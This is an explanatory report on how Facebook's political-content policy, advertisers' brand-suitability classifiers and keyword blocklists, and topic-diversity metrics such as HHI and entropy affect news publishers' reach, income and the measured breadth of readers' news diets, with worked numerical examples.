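Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026) found in *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* that the 2021 change reduced the volume of political posts by only about 0.4% to 0.6% and left politics' share of all posts unchanged. They counted everything posted by pages and groups that 1,115 US users followed, whether or not Facebook showed it to anyone. The two studies appear to conflict but are compatible, because pages could have kept posting about politics while Facebook moved those posts down the feed.

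The same data show why users and publishers might have seen the policy so differently. Politics made up 18% of the posts from the pages and groups that people followed, while Meta said it was about 3% of what people saw on Facebook. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the researchers used their own classifier and because the pages and groups people followed supplied only 30% to 40% of what they saw in their feeds. If Meta's figure is right, an average user would hardly notice if half of the political posts disappeared, but a publisher that mostly covers politics could lose half its audience on the platform.

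The best direct measurements of views come from politicians' posts. Giglietto (2026), in *A Pretty Blunt Approach*, analysed posts by 281 members of the Italian parliament who won seats in both 2018 and 2022. Their average views per post fell by 72%, from about 53,000 in the first nine months of 2021 to 15,000 between January 2023 and March 2025, then rose to about 35,000 after the reversal. The decline began in September 2021, ten months before Meta announced that it had applied the policy worldwide. Giglietto had no comparison group of non-political pages, but the fall and the recovery both fit Meta's changes. Meta's election reports to the European Union did not mention the policy.

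These figures also suggest that reaction counts should be interpreted cautiously. After the reversal, the Italian politicians received 27% more reactions per post than in early 2021, but 35% fewer views. Reactions to news outlets may likewise show the right direction of a change but not its size.

Giglietto also followed 146 accounts classed as extremist, many of them hostile to vaccines and mainstream media. Their views per post fell by 24%, but they posted about 60% more often, and their total weekly views rose by 14%. It is unclear whether they posted more in response to the policy. A newspaper could also post more often, but original reporting on a strike takes much longer to produce than a post attacking vaccines.

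### Three ways to lose readers

If the hospital strike report gets far fewer readers than expected from an aggregator or social platform, the service may have filed it under the wrong topic, filed it correctly under a topic that it shows to fewer people, or had no category for the subject. Each problem has a different remedy, but the publisher's traffic report would look much the same in all three cases.

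Aggregators almost certainly file some articles under the wrong topic, but no published audit of Google News or Apple News has measured how often. In the closest documented case at Meta, Engadget reports that Instagram blocked several LGBTQ hashtags for months because it treated them as sexually suggestive. The company called this an error. Publishers need a way to report misfiled articles to someone with the power to correct them.

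**Showing a topic less** is the best documented of these harms, thanks to Meta's own announcements and the Italian data. The publisher's dispute here is with the policy, so a more accurate classifier wouldn't help, because it would find more of the political posts that Meta wanted to show less. Appealing the label wouldn't help either if the strike report really is political.

Publishers can no longer create a missing category on their own Google News pages, because Google has removed custom sections. It is not known whether this reduced the number of people who read about subjects such as labour. Publishers could find out by pooling their traffic figures from before and after March 2025. If labour stories lost more Google News readers at newspapers that had a labour section there than at newspapers that never had one, the missing category would be a likely cause.

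## Advertising systems that sort news by topic

Software can also reduce what an article earns from the readers it does reach. Advertisers use their own systems to judge each page, mainly by its text and title, so changing the publisher's tag on the hospital strike report from politics to labour may make no difference.

### From page to auction

In the advertising industry, *brand safety* concerns content that no advertiser wants to fund, such as terrorist propaganda, while *brand suitability* concerns lawful material that some advertisers accept and others avoid. Most disputes over news are about suitability, though people often use "brand safety" for both.

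Firms such as DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science (IAS) read pages in advance and give each one a category and usually a level of risk, according to *Explaining brand safety* (Rijo, 2026). When someone opens a news report about a strike, the publisher auctions the advertising space in milliseconds. An airline's bidding software looks up the page's stored category and doesn't bid if the airline has excluded it. Code attached to the advertisement can check the page again as it loads and block the advertisement.

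Rating firms may not yet have assessed breaking news stories. Some advertisers refuse all unrated pages, which costs publishers money on their newest stories. Those that accept unrated pages risk appearing beside coverage they meant to avoid. Google's *Sensitive categories in Display & Video 360 brand safety targeting* warns that advertisers may have to wait several days before they can block coverage of a recent event.

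When an advertiser avoids a page, the publisher may still sell the space to another for less. Suppose the best offer for space beside a report on a strike would have been £4 per 1,000 views, but the highest bidders all avoid industrial disputes and the best remaining offer is £1.50. At 40,000 views, the publisher earns £60 instead of £160. The share of advertisers that avoid a page is therefore a poor guide to the share of income lost. The publisher sees the low price but often not the reason, because the standard auction messages have no field for a suitability rating.

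### What advertisers can exclude

Advertising taxonomies include ordinary subjects, which help advertisers find suitable pages, but the lists used for blocking consist of risk categories. In *Inconsistencies in Classification of Online News Articles*, Smith, Grossman and colleagues (2026) compared the lists of three rating firms and found that Oracle had 10 categories, DoubleVerify 17 and IAS 29.

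| Subject of the story | Oracle | IAS | DoubleVerify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | Crime | Crime | Crime |
| War | Military | Death, injury or military conflict | No separate category |
| Epidemic | No category | Infectious diseases | No category |
| Protest | No category | Protests | No category |
| Flood | No category | Natural disasters | Natural disasters |

The industry used to share a framework from the Global Alliance for Responsible Media, an advertisers' body that closed in August 2024 after the social platform X sued. Smith and colleagues want a new common standard with clear definitions, outside audits and a way for publishers to appeal. That has become harder in the United States, where a settlement bars the six largest advertising agencies from agreeing common brand-safety standards (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Secures Victory to Restore Competition and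 Free Speech*, 2026). Federal and state authorities had accused the agencies of using such standards to deprive news and opinion sites, particularly conservative ones, of income.

Google has made its own categories broader. On 1 October 2026, its buying tool for large advertisers replaced most of its specific exclusions, such as tragedy, with three levels of strictness and ten themes, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Google drops DV360 sensitive categories, leaving 3 tiers and 10 themes*. Google's *Brand suitability* describes one theme, "News (recent)", that covers recently announced news on any subject. Another, "News (sensitive)", combines crimes, accidents and natural incidents with commentary on controversial social and political issues. An airline that excludes this theme to avoid plane crashes may therefore also exclude reports about strikes.

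### Keyword blocking and whole-article classifiers

In *keyword blocking*, an advertiser supplies a list of words, and software keeps its ads off pages that contain any of them, sometimes checking only the web address. A classifier analyses the whole article. The table shows how each method might treat four invented stories if the advertiser wants to avoid violent crime and blocks "shoot" and words formed from it.

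| Story | Keyword list | Whole-article classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Football report: a striker shoots wide in the cup final | Blocks | Allows as sport |
| Film review: a comedy about a chaotic film shoot | Blocks | Allows as entertainment |
| Crime report: police investigate a nightclub shooting | Blocks | Blocks as crime |
| Crime report: a man is found stabbed outside a nightclub | Allows | Blocks as crime |

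The list wrongly blocks the first two stories and misses the last. Real lists make similar mistakes. AdExchanger's *Keyword Blocking Demonetized More Than Half Of Reuters' Brand-Safe Stories* cites an article about the filming of "The Devil Wears Prada 2" that a list would have blocked because its web address contained "shot". Some advertisers added "Paris" to their lists after the Notre-Dame fire in 2019, never removed it, and later avoided coverage of the Paris Olympics.

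*Advertiser blocklists spread during pandemic and have only got worse* (Allan, 2026) describes one advertiser's blocklist of 34,000 words in 22 languages. Allan speaks for Newsworks, which promotes UK news publishers to advertisers. The article's examples of commonly blocked words include "strike", so a list might block the hospital report because of a word that also appears in football coverage.

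Classifiers avoid many of these mistakes but make others. Smith and colleagues found that IAS had rated an article about a Samsung phone update as high-risk for drugs, and one about plans for an Arizona highway as medium-risk for adult content. DoubleVerify did not flag death or injury in a story that reported nine deaths from exploding pagers.

### How much ordinary news advertisers avoid

The best independent evidence comes from a study by Smith and colleagues at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, funded by the US National Science Foundation and two private endowments. One of the six researchers works at DeepSee.io, an advertising technology firm. They collected ratings for 3,219 articles on 51 popular news sites. Overall, 44% of the articles were rated unsafe by at least one of the three firms. On general news sites, the share was 52%.

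The firms often disagreed. On articles that both firms had rated, Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.42 for IAS and Oracle and 0.19 for IAS and DoubleVerify. The usual minimum is 0.67. A publisher would find it hard to learn from such ratings how to avoid losing advertisements.

Smith and colleagues counted an article as unsafe if a firm had flagged it in any category, even at low risk, so the 44% figure is not the share of articles that advertisers blocked. A brewer that excludes only stories about alcohol, for example, would still advertise on most of the flagged articles. The researchers had no human ratings to show which firm was right, and they could study only sites that had chosen to install the firms' tools.

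In a 2025 test by IAS and Reuters, a typical keyword list would have flagged 54% of the pages in the Reuters news section that IAS's classifier rated suitable for advertising, compared with about 4% in the lifestyle section. Both companies have a stake in the result, since Reuters sells advertising space and IAS sells the classifier. The test involved no real campaigns. IAS says that keywords alone block just 0.25% of the advertisements that pass through its platform. That figure doesn't contradict the test result, because it covers more than news and leaves out advertisers that avoid news sites altogether. But it suggests that the 54% greatly overstates the advertising lost.

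#### The subjects affected

Crime and violent death stand out in the ratings. Of the 234 articles that Oracle rated unsafe, 120 were flagged for crime and 118 for death or injury. War and health appear often in accounts of keyword lists, which include "war", "explosion" and, from 2020, "coronavirus". Allan reports that advertisers' systems wrongly blocked 45% of the publisher Reach's coverage of the Euro 2024 football final, according to Reach's own advertising platform.

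There is less evidence about coverage of minorities, and most of it comes from interested parties. *The Economic Costs of Keyword Blacklists for Online Publishers* (2020), a notice from the World Federation of Advertisers, reports that keyword lists wrongly flagged 73% of neutral or positive LGBT news. That research came from CHEQ, a firm that sells advertising verification. Smith and colleagues found a *New Yorker* article about Black identity that Oracle had flagged as crime, but had too few such articles to test for a pattern.

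#### The cost to publishers

The most quoted estimate is that keyword blocking cost US publishers $2.8 billion in 2019, equal to almost a quarter of the $12 billion that news publishers there earned from digital advertising that year. The estimate is out of date and comes from research that CHEQ (2019) commissioned with the University of Baltimore. The researchers found that keywords blocked 57% of safe articles on premium news sites and used that rate to calculate the loss. Any such calculation depends heavily on what other advertisers would pay for the same space.

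Publishers' own estimates are lower or narrower in scope. The Current quotes Joshua Brandau, a former marketing chief at the *Los Angeles Times*, who thinks keyword lists cost the paper up to 12% of its revenue from automated advertising sales. In 2020, Newsworks forecast that blocking pandemic-related words would cost UK publishers up to £50 million.

Few figures compare income across topics. One comes from Vice, which found that its coverage of George Floyd's killing and the protests that followed earned 57% less than its other news, according to Adalytics' *Tens of thousands of news articles are labeled as unsafe for advertisers*. The gap is consistent with advertisers avoiding the subject, though some may have withdrawn without using a classifier or keyword list.

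Advertisers' systems very likely lower publishers' income from some subjects, but the evidence doesn't give a reliable figure for the average loss. No independent study seems to have measured income by topic.

### Do advertisements suffer beside hard news?

Advertisers fear that readers will associate a brand with the bad news next to it. Simonov, Valletti and Veiga (2024), in *Attention Spillovers from News to Ads*, tested this on 1,013 people in the UK and the United States in the summer of 2020. Each person read nine recent newspaper articles. Eight carried advertisements for well-known brands, which the researchers paired with the articles at random. The hard news was about Covid-19 and the Black Lives Matter protests, two subjects that advertisers often blocked at the time. Software used participants' cameras to track where they looked. Afterwards, participants picked out the brands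 they remembered. For each brand, they also chose between a voucher and a smaller amount of cash, knowing that they would receive one of their choices.

People spent less time on the hard news, and so less time looking at the advertisements beside it. But each second of attention to an advertisement beside hard news had at least as much effect on memory and purchases as a second beside soft news. Overall, Simonov and colleagues found no evidence that hard news made advertising less effective. Imperial College London's Covid-19 fund and the NET Institute paid for the study, and an advertising research agency supplied the eye-tracking technology. The researchers didn't test how the match between brand and story affects the result, for example when an airline advertises beside a report of a plane crash.

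Much larger surveys by Stagwell, an advertising group, had similar results. Its polling company, HarrisX, surveyed 49,990 US adults in 2024 and 22,116 in the UK. The UK survey tested six advertisements beside eight kinds of story, according to World Media Group's *Stagwell research shows advertising next to news has no negative impact*. EMARKETER's *Why advertisers should rethink avoiding news publishers* (2026) cites Stagwell figures showing that 63% of people said they would buy from a brand advertised beside crime news, compared with 64% beside sport. These surveys recorded what people said they would do, and Stagwell has campaigned for brands to advertise in news.

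*Brands in Unsafe Places* reports six main experiments, with 296 to 537 participants each, in which truly offensive, or "unsafe", content generally lowered people's trust in a brand advertised beside it. One of these, with 327 people, also tested negative but safe content, which was sad or alarming. The brand's average rating was 3.80 beside unsafe content, 4.47 beside negative but safe content and 4.49 beside neutral content. The negative but safe content did no detectable harm, which fits the results for hard news.

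The same research examined 6.7 million tweets about 86 brands before and after publicised incidents of their ads appearing beside unsafe content. The tone became more negative, but by at most about 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. Advertisers still have reasons to be careful, since a marketing manager may be blamed for one embarrassing screenshot but is unlikely to get credit for the sales that news advertising brings in. In 2017, more than 250 advertisers suspended their spending after *The Times* reported that ads for well-known brands were appearing beside extremist videos on YouTube.

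In a survey by the News Alliance, a coalition that promotes advertising in news, 61% of advertisers called news "too polarising" for brands, according to The Media Leader, which is a member of the coalition. Among advertising agency staff, 45% admitted leaving news out of plans because they assumed their clients were biased against it. A better classifier wouldn't change those plans, because staff ruled out news without classifying any pages.

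### Do newsrooms then cover these subjects less?

The claim that lost advertising makes newsrooms neglect hard news is supported by testimony, assertion and some indirect research. Simonov and colleagues write that blocking discourages publishers from investing in hard news, but their experiment studied readers and advertisements, not newsrooms. In a Fortune opinion piece (2025), Stagwell says that falling revenue forces newsrooms to lay off journalists. AdExchanger's *News Orgs Are Done Begging For Ad Dollars* links blocklists to 3,000 newsroom job cuts in one year, but doesn't separate the effect of blocking from that of the industry's other troubles. Job cuts also don't show that the mix of topics has changed, since a smaller newsroom might cover every topic a little less.

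Naked Capitalism's *Advertiser Block Lists as a Threat to Media Integrity* (2023) cites research in which news outlets adjusted their content to avoid upsetting businesses. This makes the claim more plausible, but an editor who softens a story about a major advertiser knows whom it might offend, whereas automated blocking often removes advertising from a story without the editor knowing. Brandau says the *Los Angeles Times* was often unaware that it was on a list. A newsroom would need figures for income by topic before it could drop a subject for earning too little.

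Covid-19 is a difficult case for the claim. Advertisers widely blocked the subject in the spring of 2020, yet it dominated the news, and visits to online media sites rose by almost 50%. Publishers could hardly have ignored the pandemic, whatever the coverage earned. Blocking is more likely to affect stories that an editor can drop without readers noticing, such as a months-long investigation into hospital staffing.

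## Measuring topic diversity with machine-made labels

To find out whether readers get a narrower range of subjects than publishers cover, researchers calculate each category's share of the labels on a set of articles and combine the shares into a score. The score depends on the formula, the list of categories, the number of articles and how often the labels are wrong.

### From labels to a score

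Suppose a reader opens ten articles: seven about sport, two about politics and one about health. The *concentration index*, or HHI, is the sum of the squared shares:

HHI = 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54

The HHI is 1 when every article belongs to the same category and falls as articles spread across categories. Dividing 1 by the HHI gives the *effective number of categories*, which is 1.85 here. The reader opened articles in three categories, but the clicks were about as concentrated as an equal split between two.

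*Shannon entropy* multiplies each share by its logarithm, adds up the results and reverses the sign, so that a higher number means more diversity. With base-2 logarithms:

entropy = −(0.7 × log₂ 0.7 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) = 1.16

To get a score between 0 and 1, researchers divide the entropy by its maximum possible value, the logarithm of the number of categories. For three categories the maximum is 1.58, so the reader's *normalised entropy* is 0.73.

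Researchers count the categories differently. Park counts only those that appear in the reader's own articles, which gives 0.73. *Quantifying time-dependent Media Agenda and Public Opinion by topic modeling* (2018) divides by the logarithm of the number of possible topics, which would give 0.28 with the 17 top-level IPTC topics. The table shows how much this choice can change the score.

| Ten clicks | HHI | Effective categories | Normalised entropy (categories opened) |
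|---|---|---|---|
| 7 sport, 2 politics, 1 health | 0.54 | 1.85 | 0.73 |
| 7 sport, 3 politics | 0.58 | 1.72 | 0.88 |
| 5 sport, 5 politics | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 football, 3 tennis, 2 politics, 1 health | 0.30 | 3.33 | 0.92 |

In the second row, the reader has swapped the only health article for another on politics. The HHI rises, as it should for a narrower diet. Normalised entropy also rises, which suggests a broader diet, because the clicks are now more evenly divided between fewer categories. If entropy is normalised by all 17 topics instead, the score correctly falls, from 0.28 to 0.22.

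The last row shows the same reading as the first, but with sport split into two categories. MIND, a public collection of Microsoft News clicks, has 20 categories and 257 subcategories, so the same reader can have two very different scores depending on which are used. Scores from different taxonomies can't be compared.

None of these measures shows which categories a reader prefers. Someone who opened seven politics articles, two on sport and one on health would also have an HHI of 0.54. *Jensen-Shannon divergence* compares two sets of shares category by category. It equals the entropy of the averaged shares minus the mean entropy of the two sets. With base-2 logarithms, it is 0 for identical shares and 1 for sets with no category in common.

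Suppose the first reader's feed was 40% sport, 30% politics, 20% health and 10% labour. Averaging those shares with the clicks gives 55%, 25%, 15% and 5%, which have an entropy of 1.60. The feed's entropy is 1.85 and the clicks' entropy is 1.16, and the average of the two is 1.50. The divergence is 1.60 minus 1.50, or 0.10. Some researchers report the square root instead, here 0.32, and call it the Jensen-Shannon distance.

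A diversity score for a whole audience can hide how narrowly each person reads. If half of an app's users open only sport and the other half only politics, their combined clicks have a normalised entropy of 1, although nobody reads more than one topic. *Understanding the Information Cocoon* (Wang, Huang and Sang, 2025) avoids this by scoring each user's recommended list separately and then averaging the scores.

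### What label errors do to the score

If a reader's articles are 80% politics and 20% health, and a classifier mislabels 20% of each topic as the other, politics keeps 64 of its 80 percentage points and gains 4 from health. The measured shares are then 68% and 32%. The HHI falls from 0.68 to 0.56, and the reader's diet looks broader than it is, because the same error rate moves more articles out of the larger category than into it.

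If the classifier instead labels half of the health articles as politics and never makes the opposite mistake, the measured shares are 90% and 10%. The HHI rises to 0.82, and the diet looks narrower than it is. This could easily happen to a small topic that shares its vocabulary with a bigger one, as labour does with politics.

Errors can also hide differences between readers. Suppose a second reader divides their time equally between politics and health. The first classifier gets this reader's shares right because it misfiles the same number of articles each way. The two readers' politics shares differ by 30 percentage points, but the labels show a difference of 18. Measured from the labels, the difference in HHI also shrinks, from 0.18 to 0.06.

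Yeste and Rosso (2026) explain the general rule in *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* and credit it to an earlier researcher, Forman. The *true positive rate* is another name for recall, and the *false positive rate* is the share of articles on other topics that the classifier wrongly labels politics. If both rates are the same for every group, the measured difference between groups shrinks to the true difference × (true positive rate − false positive rate). In the example, this gives 30 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 18.

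A category's measured share can be right even when many labels are wrong, as with "other" in the earlier audit example. *A Bayesian Approach for Accurate Classification-Based Aggregates* (2019) states that counts of machine-made labels are biased unless precision equals recall.

The HHI can also change little when a classifier mislabels much of a small topic. In the same example, the classifier found only 15 of 40 labour stories, but the HHI across the four categories rises only from 0.487 with the correct labels to 0.493 with the classifier's. Even if every labour story were counted as politics, it would reach only 0.503, because a topic with a 4% share adds 0.0016 to the index. Entropy would fall more, from 1.38 to 1.22. Anyone concerned about labour coverage should report labour's share as well as an overall score.

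Counting categories has the opposite weakness. If a reader opens ten sport articles and the classifier labels one as health, the number of categories doubles.

### Correcting the shares with a hand-labelled sample

Researchers often publish a classifier's accuracy and then use its labels as if they were correct. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan, 2023) reviewed 48 studies that used trained text classifiers. Of these, 85% reported measures such as precision or recall, but only one corrected its results for the classifier's errors.

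Even a highly accurate classifier can produce false findings. TeBlunthuis and colleagues tested Perspective, a program that detects toxic comments, on 448,000 news-site comments that people had already labelled. Perspective was 92% accurate, but it wrongly flagged comments more often when they mentioned race or ethnicity. Comments with more likes were slightly less toxic according to Perspective's labels, but the researchers detected no such relationship when they used the human labels.

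One correction works backwards from the classifier's error rates. *AuAu* (2026), a study of authoritarian leanings in language models, uses this formula:

true share = (measured share − false positive rate) ÷ (true positive rate − false positive rate)

For the reader whose politics share appeared to be 68%, this gives a corrected share of (0.68 − 0.20) ÷ (0.80 − 0.20), or 80%. A researcher can estimate both rates from a random sample of hand-labelled articles and correct every category's share before calculating the HHI.

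If the sample is too small, the formula may give an impossible result. For example, if a category's measured share is 15%, but the rates estimated from the sample are by chance 20% for false positives and 80% for true positives, the corrected share is about −8%.

The formula also assumes that error rates are the same in every group being compared. Yeste and Rosso tested this on 14,569 sentences from news articles and party manifestos, which experts had labelled with 19 human values, such as security. Among sentences that lacked one particular value, the classifier wrongly flagged it in 8.1% of those from manifestos and 2.8% of those from news. Corrections based on a single set of error rates exaggerated the differences between manifestos and news by a factor of 2.6 to 3.9. Values in single sentences are much harder to label than the topics of whole articles, so the exaggeration would probably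 be smaller for topics. But the same problem could affect a comparison of tabloids with broadsheets.

Correcting each group with its own sample is safer. In *prediction-powered inference*, the researcher measures the classifier's average error on the hand-labelled articles and subtracts it from the classifier's result for the whole collection. For example, the classifier might label 32% of all articles as health. In the hand-labelled sample, it labels 31% as health, while people label 19% as health. The classifier's share is 12 points too high in the sample, so the corrected share for the whole collection is 20%.

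Yeste and Rosso used such corrections to compare texts written in nine languages. With about 58 hand-labelled documents per language, they detected 86% of the clear differences, compared with 49% using ordinary counts. About 20 per language were enough to do better than ordinary counts on those differences. The method still depends on the sample being typical. *High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X* (2026), which uses it on tweets, notes that it assumes the classifier makes the same kinds of error throughout the period, which would not be true if there were drift.

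The classifier's settings also affect the counts. Yeste and Rosso's classifier gave each value a probability and applied the label if that probability reached a threshold. With the default threshold, it found 39% too few mentions of values, and with the threshold that gave the best macro-F1, it found 28% too many. Thresholds chosen to match how often the experts used each label brought the total within 1%. A publisher that tunes its classifier for the best F1 score may therefore make its counts less accurate.

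*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) found that corrections reduced false findings but made researchers more likely to miss real effects. A moderate number of human labels alone balanced these two risks well. TeBlunthuis and colleagues similarly advise labelling a sample by hand first and using a classifier only if the sample can't answer the question. According to *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025), researchers have no formula for deciding when a correction is better than collecting more expert labels.

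TeBlunthuis and colleagues also acknowledge that their methods treat the human labels as correct. This assumption is reasonable for weather or sport but doubtful for economy stories, which careful annotators often label differently.

### Few clicks and a fair comparison

Even with perfect labels, a short list of articles tends to look narrower than a long one. Imagine a feed that is equally divided among four topics, so its HHI is 0.25. If a reader opens articles at random, the average HHI of the clicks will be:

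expected HHI = feed's HHI + (1 − feed's HHI) ÷ number of clicks

With five clicks, that is 0.25 + 0.75 ÷ 5, or 0.40. The reader appears to have narrowed the feed, even though they prefer no topic. Entropy has the same problem. Montgomery-Smith and Schürmann (2014) note in *Unbiased Estimators for Entropy and Class Number* that the usual calculation from a sample systematically underestimates it.

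*Count matching* deals with this by comparing equal numbers of articles. If a reader opened five articles, a program draws five at random from those the app recommended, calculates their score, and repeats this many times. The average of these scores can then be fairly compared with the score for the five articles the reader opened.

Park, a researcher at Korea University, used 300 such draws per user in the audit of mobile news app logs described earlier, which covered six months. Before matching, the recommendations looked far more diverse than the clicks, with the largest category making up 37% of recommended articles and 69% of clicked ones.

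| Recommended compared with clicked articles | How much narrower the clicks were |
|---|---|
| Normalised entropy, all users combined (0.835 and 0.540) | 0.295 |
| Normalised entropy, averaged over users | 0.288 |
| The same after count matching, users with at least five clicks | 0.032 |
| The same after count matching, users with at least ten clicks | 0.010 |
| HHI after count matching, users with the fullest records | 0.082 |

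Count matching removed most of the entropy gap, which fell from 0.288 to 0.032, though some of the fall may have come from leaving out users with fewer than five clicks, whose scores are the least reliable. For users with at least ten clicks, the remaining gap was close to zero. Park also compared the range of publishers and found no reliable narrowing after matching.

The HHI gap is the stronger evidence that people chose a narrower mix than the app recommended. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.064 to 0.101, and each user's largest category took up 6.9 percentage points more of the clicks than of the matched recommendations. The entropy and HHI results can differ because Park's normalised entropy counts only the categories present in each set of articles. Normalised entropy may therefore not fall when a reader drops a topic altogether, as the table of ten clicks showed.

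The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the clicks and the matched recommendations was 0.471, which suggests that the mix of topics also differed. Some of this divergence is due to chance, because two small random samples from the same feed would differ too.

#### What the audit can't settle

The HHI gap comes from 251 people, 16% of the profiles. To be included, they needed at least five clicks, 20 recommended items, clicks on two different days and two stated interests. The result may not apply to people who rarely use the app, or to other apps.

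The comparison also leaves out much of what readers could have seen. Headline sections supplied 65% of the clicks and category tabs another 14%, but the recommendation logs don't record everything those sections and tabs offered. If the headlines were mostly about politics one week, the clicks of someone who opened several of them would look less diverse than their recommendations, even if they had no special interest in politics. Count matching doesn't fix this, because it draws from a user's recommendations over the whole six months, while the clicks may come from a few days.

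Readers' interests probably explain part of the gap. For 77% of 698 users, the category they clicked most was one of their stated interests, compared with 62% when Park shuffled the interest lists among users. But the study was observational, so it can't separate the effects of interests, app design and ranking.

Park also did not test the app's category labels. The true HHI gap could be larger than 0.082 if the classifier made equal errors in both directions, and larger or smaller if it absorbed small topics into large ones. A researcher with access to the logs could start by hand-labelling the most-opened articles, since each corrected label would correct the topic recorded for every click on that article.

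### Why topics can't stand in for viewpoints

None of these scores depends on what the articles argue. Suppose a reader opens ten articles on ten topics, all of which support the government. The HHI is 0.10, the lowest possible for ten articles. If another reader opens ten articles labelled "labour" about the hospital strike, in which nurses, patients, ministers and economists disagree, the HHI is 1, the highest possible, although this reader has encountered more opinions.

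A recommender can also suggest articles on a topic that interests a reader but from a viewpoint the reader doesn't want. In *The Interaction between Political Typology and Filter Bubbles in News Recommendation Algorithms*, Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2021) simulated readers whose views varied by subject. Those who were conservative on most issues but liberal on health care received more conservative articles about health care than they wanted. A count of topics would miss this mismatch because it would record only that they had read about health care.

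Topic labels might still be useful if they predicted how articles presented their subjects. Dattawad, Daffara and Ceron (2025) tested this in *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations*, using 15 *frames*, which are ways of presenting a story, such as economic, moral or legal. They measured the association between topic category and frame with Cramér's V, which ranges from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (perfectly associated), and found values of 0.33 in Danish news and 0.25 in Brazilian news.

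These figures suggest that categories are a poor substitute for frames, but the evidence has weaknesses. Most of the Brazilian categories were states, not topics. The program that identified the frames was right for only 53% of articles in a Portuguese test, and random errors would make any association look weaker. Frames also differ from opinions, since two articles can both discuss the cost of a strike but disagree about who should pay.

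The same formulas can measure viewpoint diversity if the articles have viewpoint labels. *Journalism-Guided Agentic In-Context Learning for News Stance Detection* (2025) sorted the positions taken in Korean news into progressive, moderate and conservative, then calculated the entropy of recommended lists. Such labels contain errors of their own, and they don't suit every article. In a Danish news collection used in *D-RDW* (2025), 79% of the articles mentioned no political party, politician or similar body, so a measure based on political actors would not cover them.

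The kind of diversity that matters depends on a service's aim. *Recommenders with a mission* (Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues, 2020) compares several ideas of what news should do for a democracy. A recommender meant to help people pursue their own interests can reasonably let a reader specialise, while one meant to support public debate should concentrate on the topics at the centre of that debate and show many opinions on each. In the week of a national hospital strike, the second kind might have low topic diversity because it was rightly concentrating on the strike.

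## Personalised ranking by topic and what experiments show

Category labels can narrow a reader's feed if a recommender counts which categories the reader opens and shows more of them. Google News used this kind of method in 2010. A German publisher later tested it on its home page, and readers' clicks became more concentrated. When a Norwegian newspaper personalised its front page without using topic labels, its readers' clicks spread slightly more evenly across sections.

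### The Google News method

*Personalized News Recommendation Based on Click Behavior* (Liu, Pedersen and Dolan, 2010) describes a system that predicts a reader's current interests from the reader's own clicks and from what everyone else is reading. Someone who opens a lot of politics stories in an election week may have no special interest in politics, so the system compares the reader's share of clicks in each category with all readers' share over the same period.

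Claussen, Peukert and Sen (2021), in *The Editor and the Algorithm*, set out the calculation in their report on the German test. Simplified to a single period, it has two steps for each category:

relative interest = reader's share of clicks ÷ all readers' share of clicks

score = current popularity × (N × relative interest + G) ÷ (N + G)

N is the number of clicks in the reader's history. Current popularity is the category's share of all readers' clicks over the last few hours or the last day. G is a number of smoothing clicks, which stop a short history from having too much influence. The full version calculates relative interest for each past period and gives more weight to periods with more clicks. It also includes a factor for how often the reader clicks on anything, which the example below sets to 1.

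The reader in this example has clicked on 40 articles, 20 of them about sport and two about health, and G is ten.

| | Sport | Health |
|---|---|---|
| Reader's share of clicks | 50% | 5% |
| All readers' share of clicks | 25% | 10% |
| Relative interest | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| After smoothing | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Current popularity | 25% | 10% |
| **Score** | **0.45** | **0.06** |

For a reader with no click history, the scores would equal the categories' current popularity, so sport would score 2.5 times as high as health. After 40 clicks, sport scores 7.5 times as high.

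When a category is as popular now as it was before, a quicker calculation gives the same answer. It treats the ten smoothing clicks as extra clicks by the reader, divided among the categories in the same proportions as everyone else's clicks. Sport gets 2.5 of them, which raises the reader's 20 sport clicks to 22.5, and health gets one, which raises the two health clicks to 3. Dividing each total by 50 gives 0.45 for sport and 0.06 for health.

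Current popularity matters more when the news changes. If an epidemic raised health to 30% of all clicks and sport fell to 20%, this reader's scores would be 0.18 for health and 0.36 for sport. Health would overtake sport for this reader only if it attracted more than three times as many clicks as sport among all readers, and most people would be getting health stories well before then.

The formula doesn't exaggerate the reader's tastes. This reader opened ten times as many sport stories as health stories, and the smoothing reduced that ratio to 7.5. How much the feed narrows depends on how the website uses the scores. A site that divided ten places in proportion to the scores would give sport four or five and still show an occasional health story, but a site that always filled a single place with the highest-scoring category would show this reader sport every time.

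Google combined the method with an older one that recommended whatever similar readers had clicked. The older method often recommended entertainment news to people who never read any, a problem that topic labels could help with. In a 34-day test with 10,000 users, people clicked on recommended stories 30% more often with the combined system than with the older method alone, and visited the site 14% more often. But total clicks on the home page did not increase, so the recommendations apparently took clicks from other parts of the page. This account comes from a review in *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues, 2026), which lists three measures for the test, covering clicks and visits but not topic diversity.

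### How clicks and wrong labels feed back

The system adds each click to the history it uses for its next prediction. If the site shows the reader more sport and the reader opens some of it, sport's score rises again. The table continues the example with ten more clicks.

| Reader's history | Sport's lead over health |
|---|---|
| No clicks | 2.5 |
| 40 clicks | 7.5 |
| 50 clicks, with the last ten divided in the same proportions as before | 7.9 |
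| 50 clicks, with eight of the last ten on sport and none on health | 10.2 |

The lead grows a little even if the reader's habits don't change, because the smoothing clicks count for less as the history gets longer. The rest of the increase, from 7.9 to 10.2, comes from the change in what the reader opened. It is a feedback loop only if the site's choices caused that change. The reader might have opened eight sport stories because the World Cup was on. Dividing by all readers' share of clicks on sport partly corrects for this. If half of all readers' clicks that week were on sport, the reader's 80% would give a relative interest of 1.6 for the week, compared with 3.2 in an ordinary week.

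The speed of such a loop depends mainly on how much of a person's reading comes through the recommender. If 30 of a reader's next 100 clicks are on recommended stories, the system learns partly from stories it selected, whereas with only three it learns almost entirely from what the reader found elsewhere on the site.

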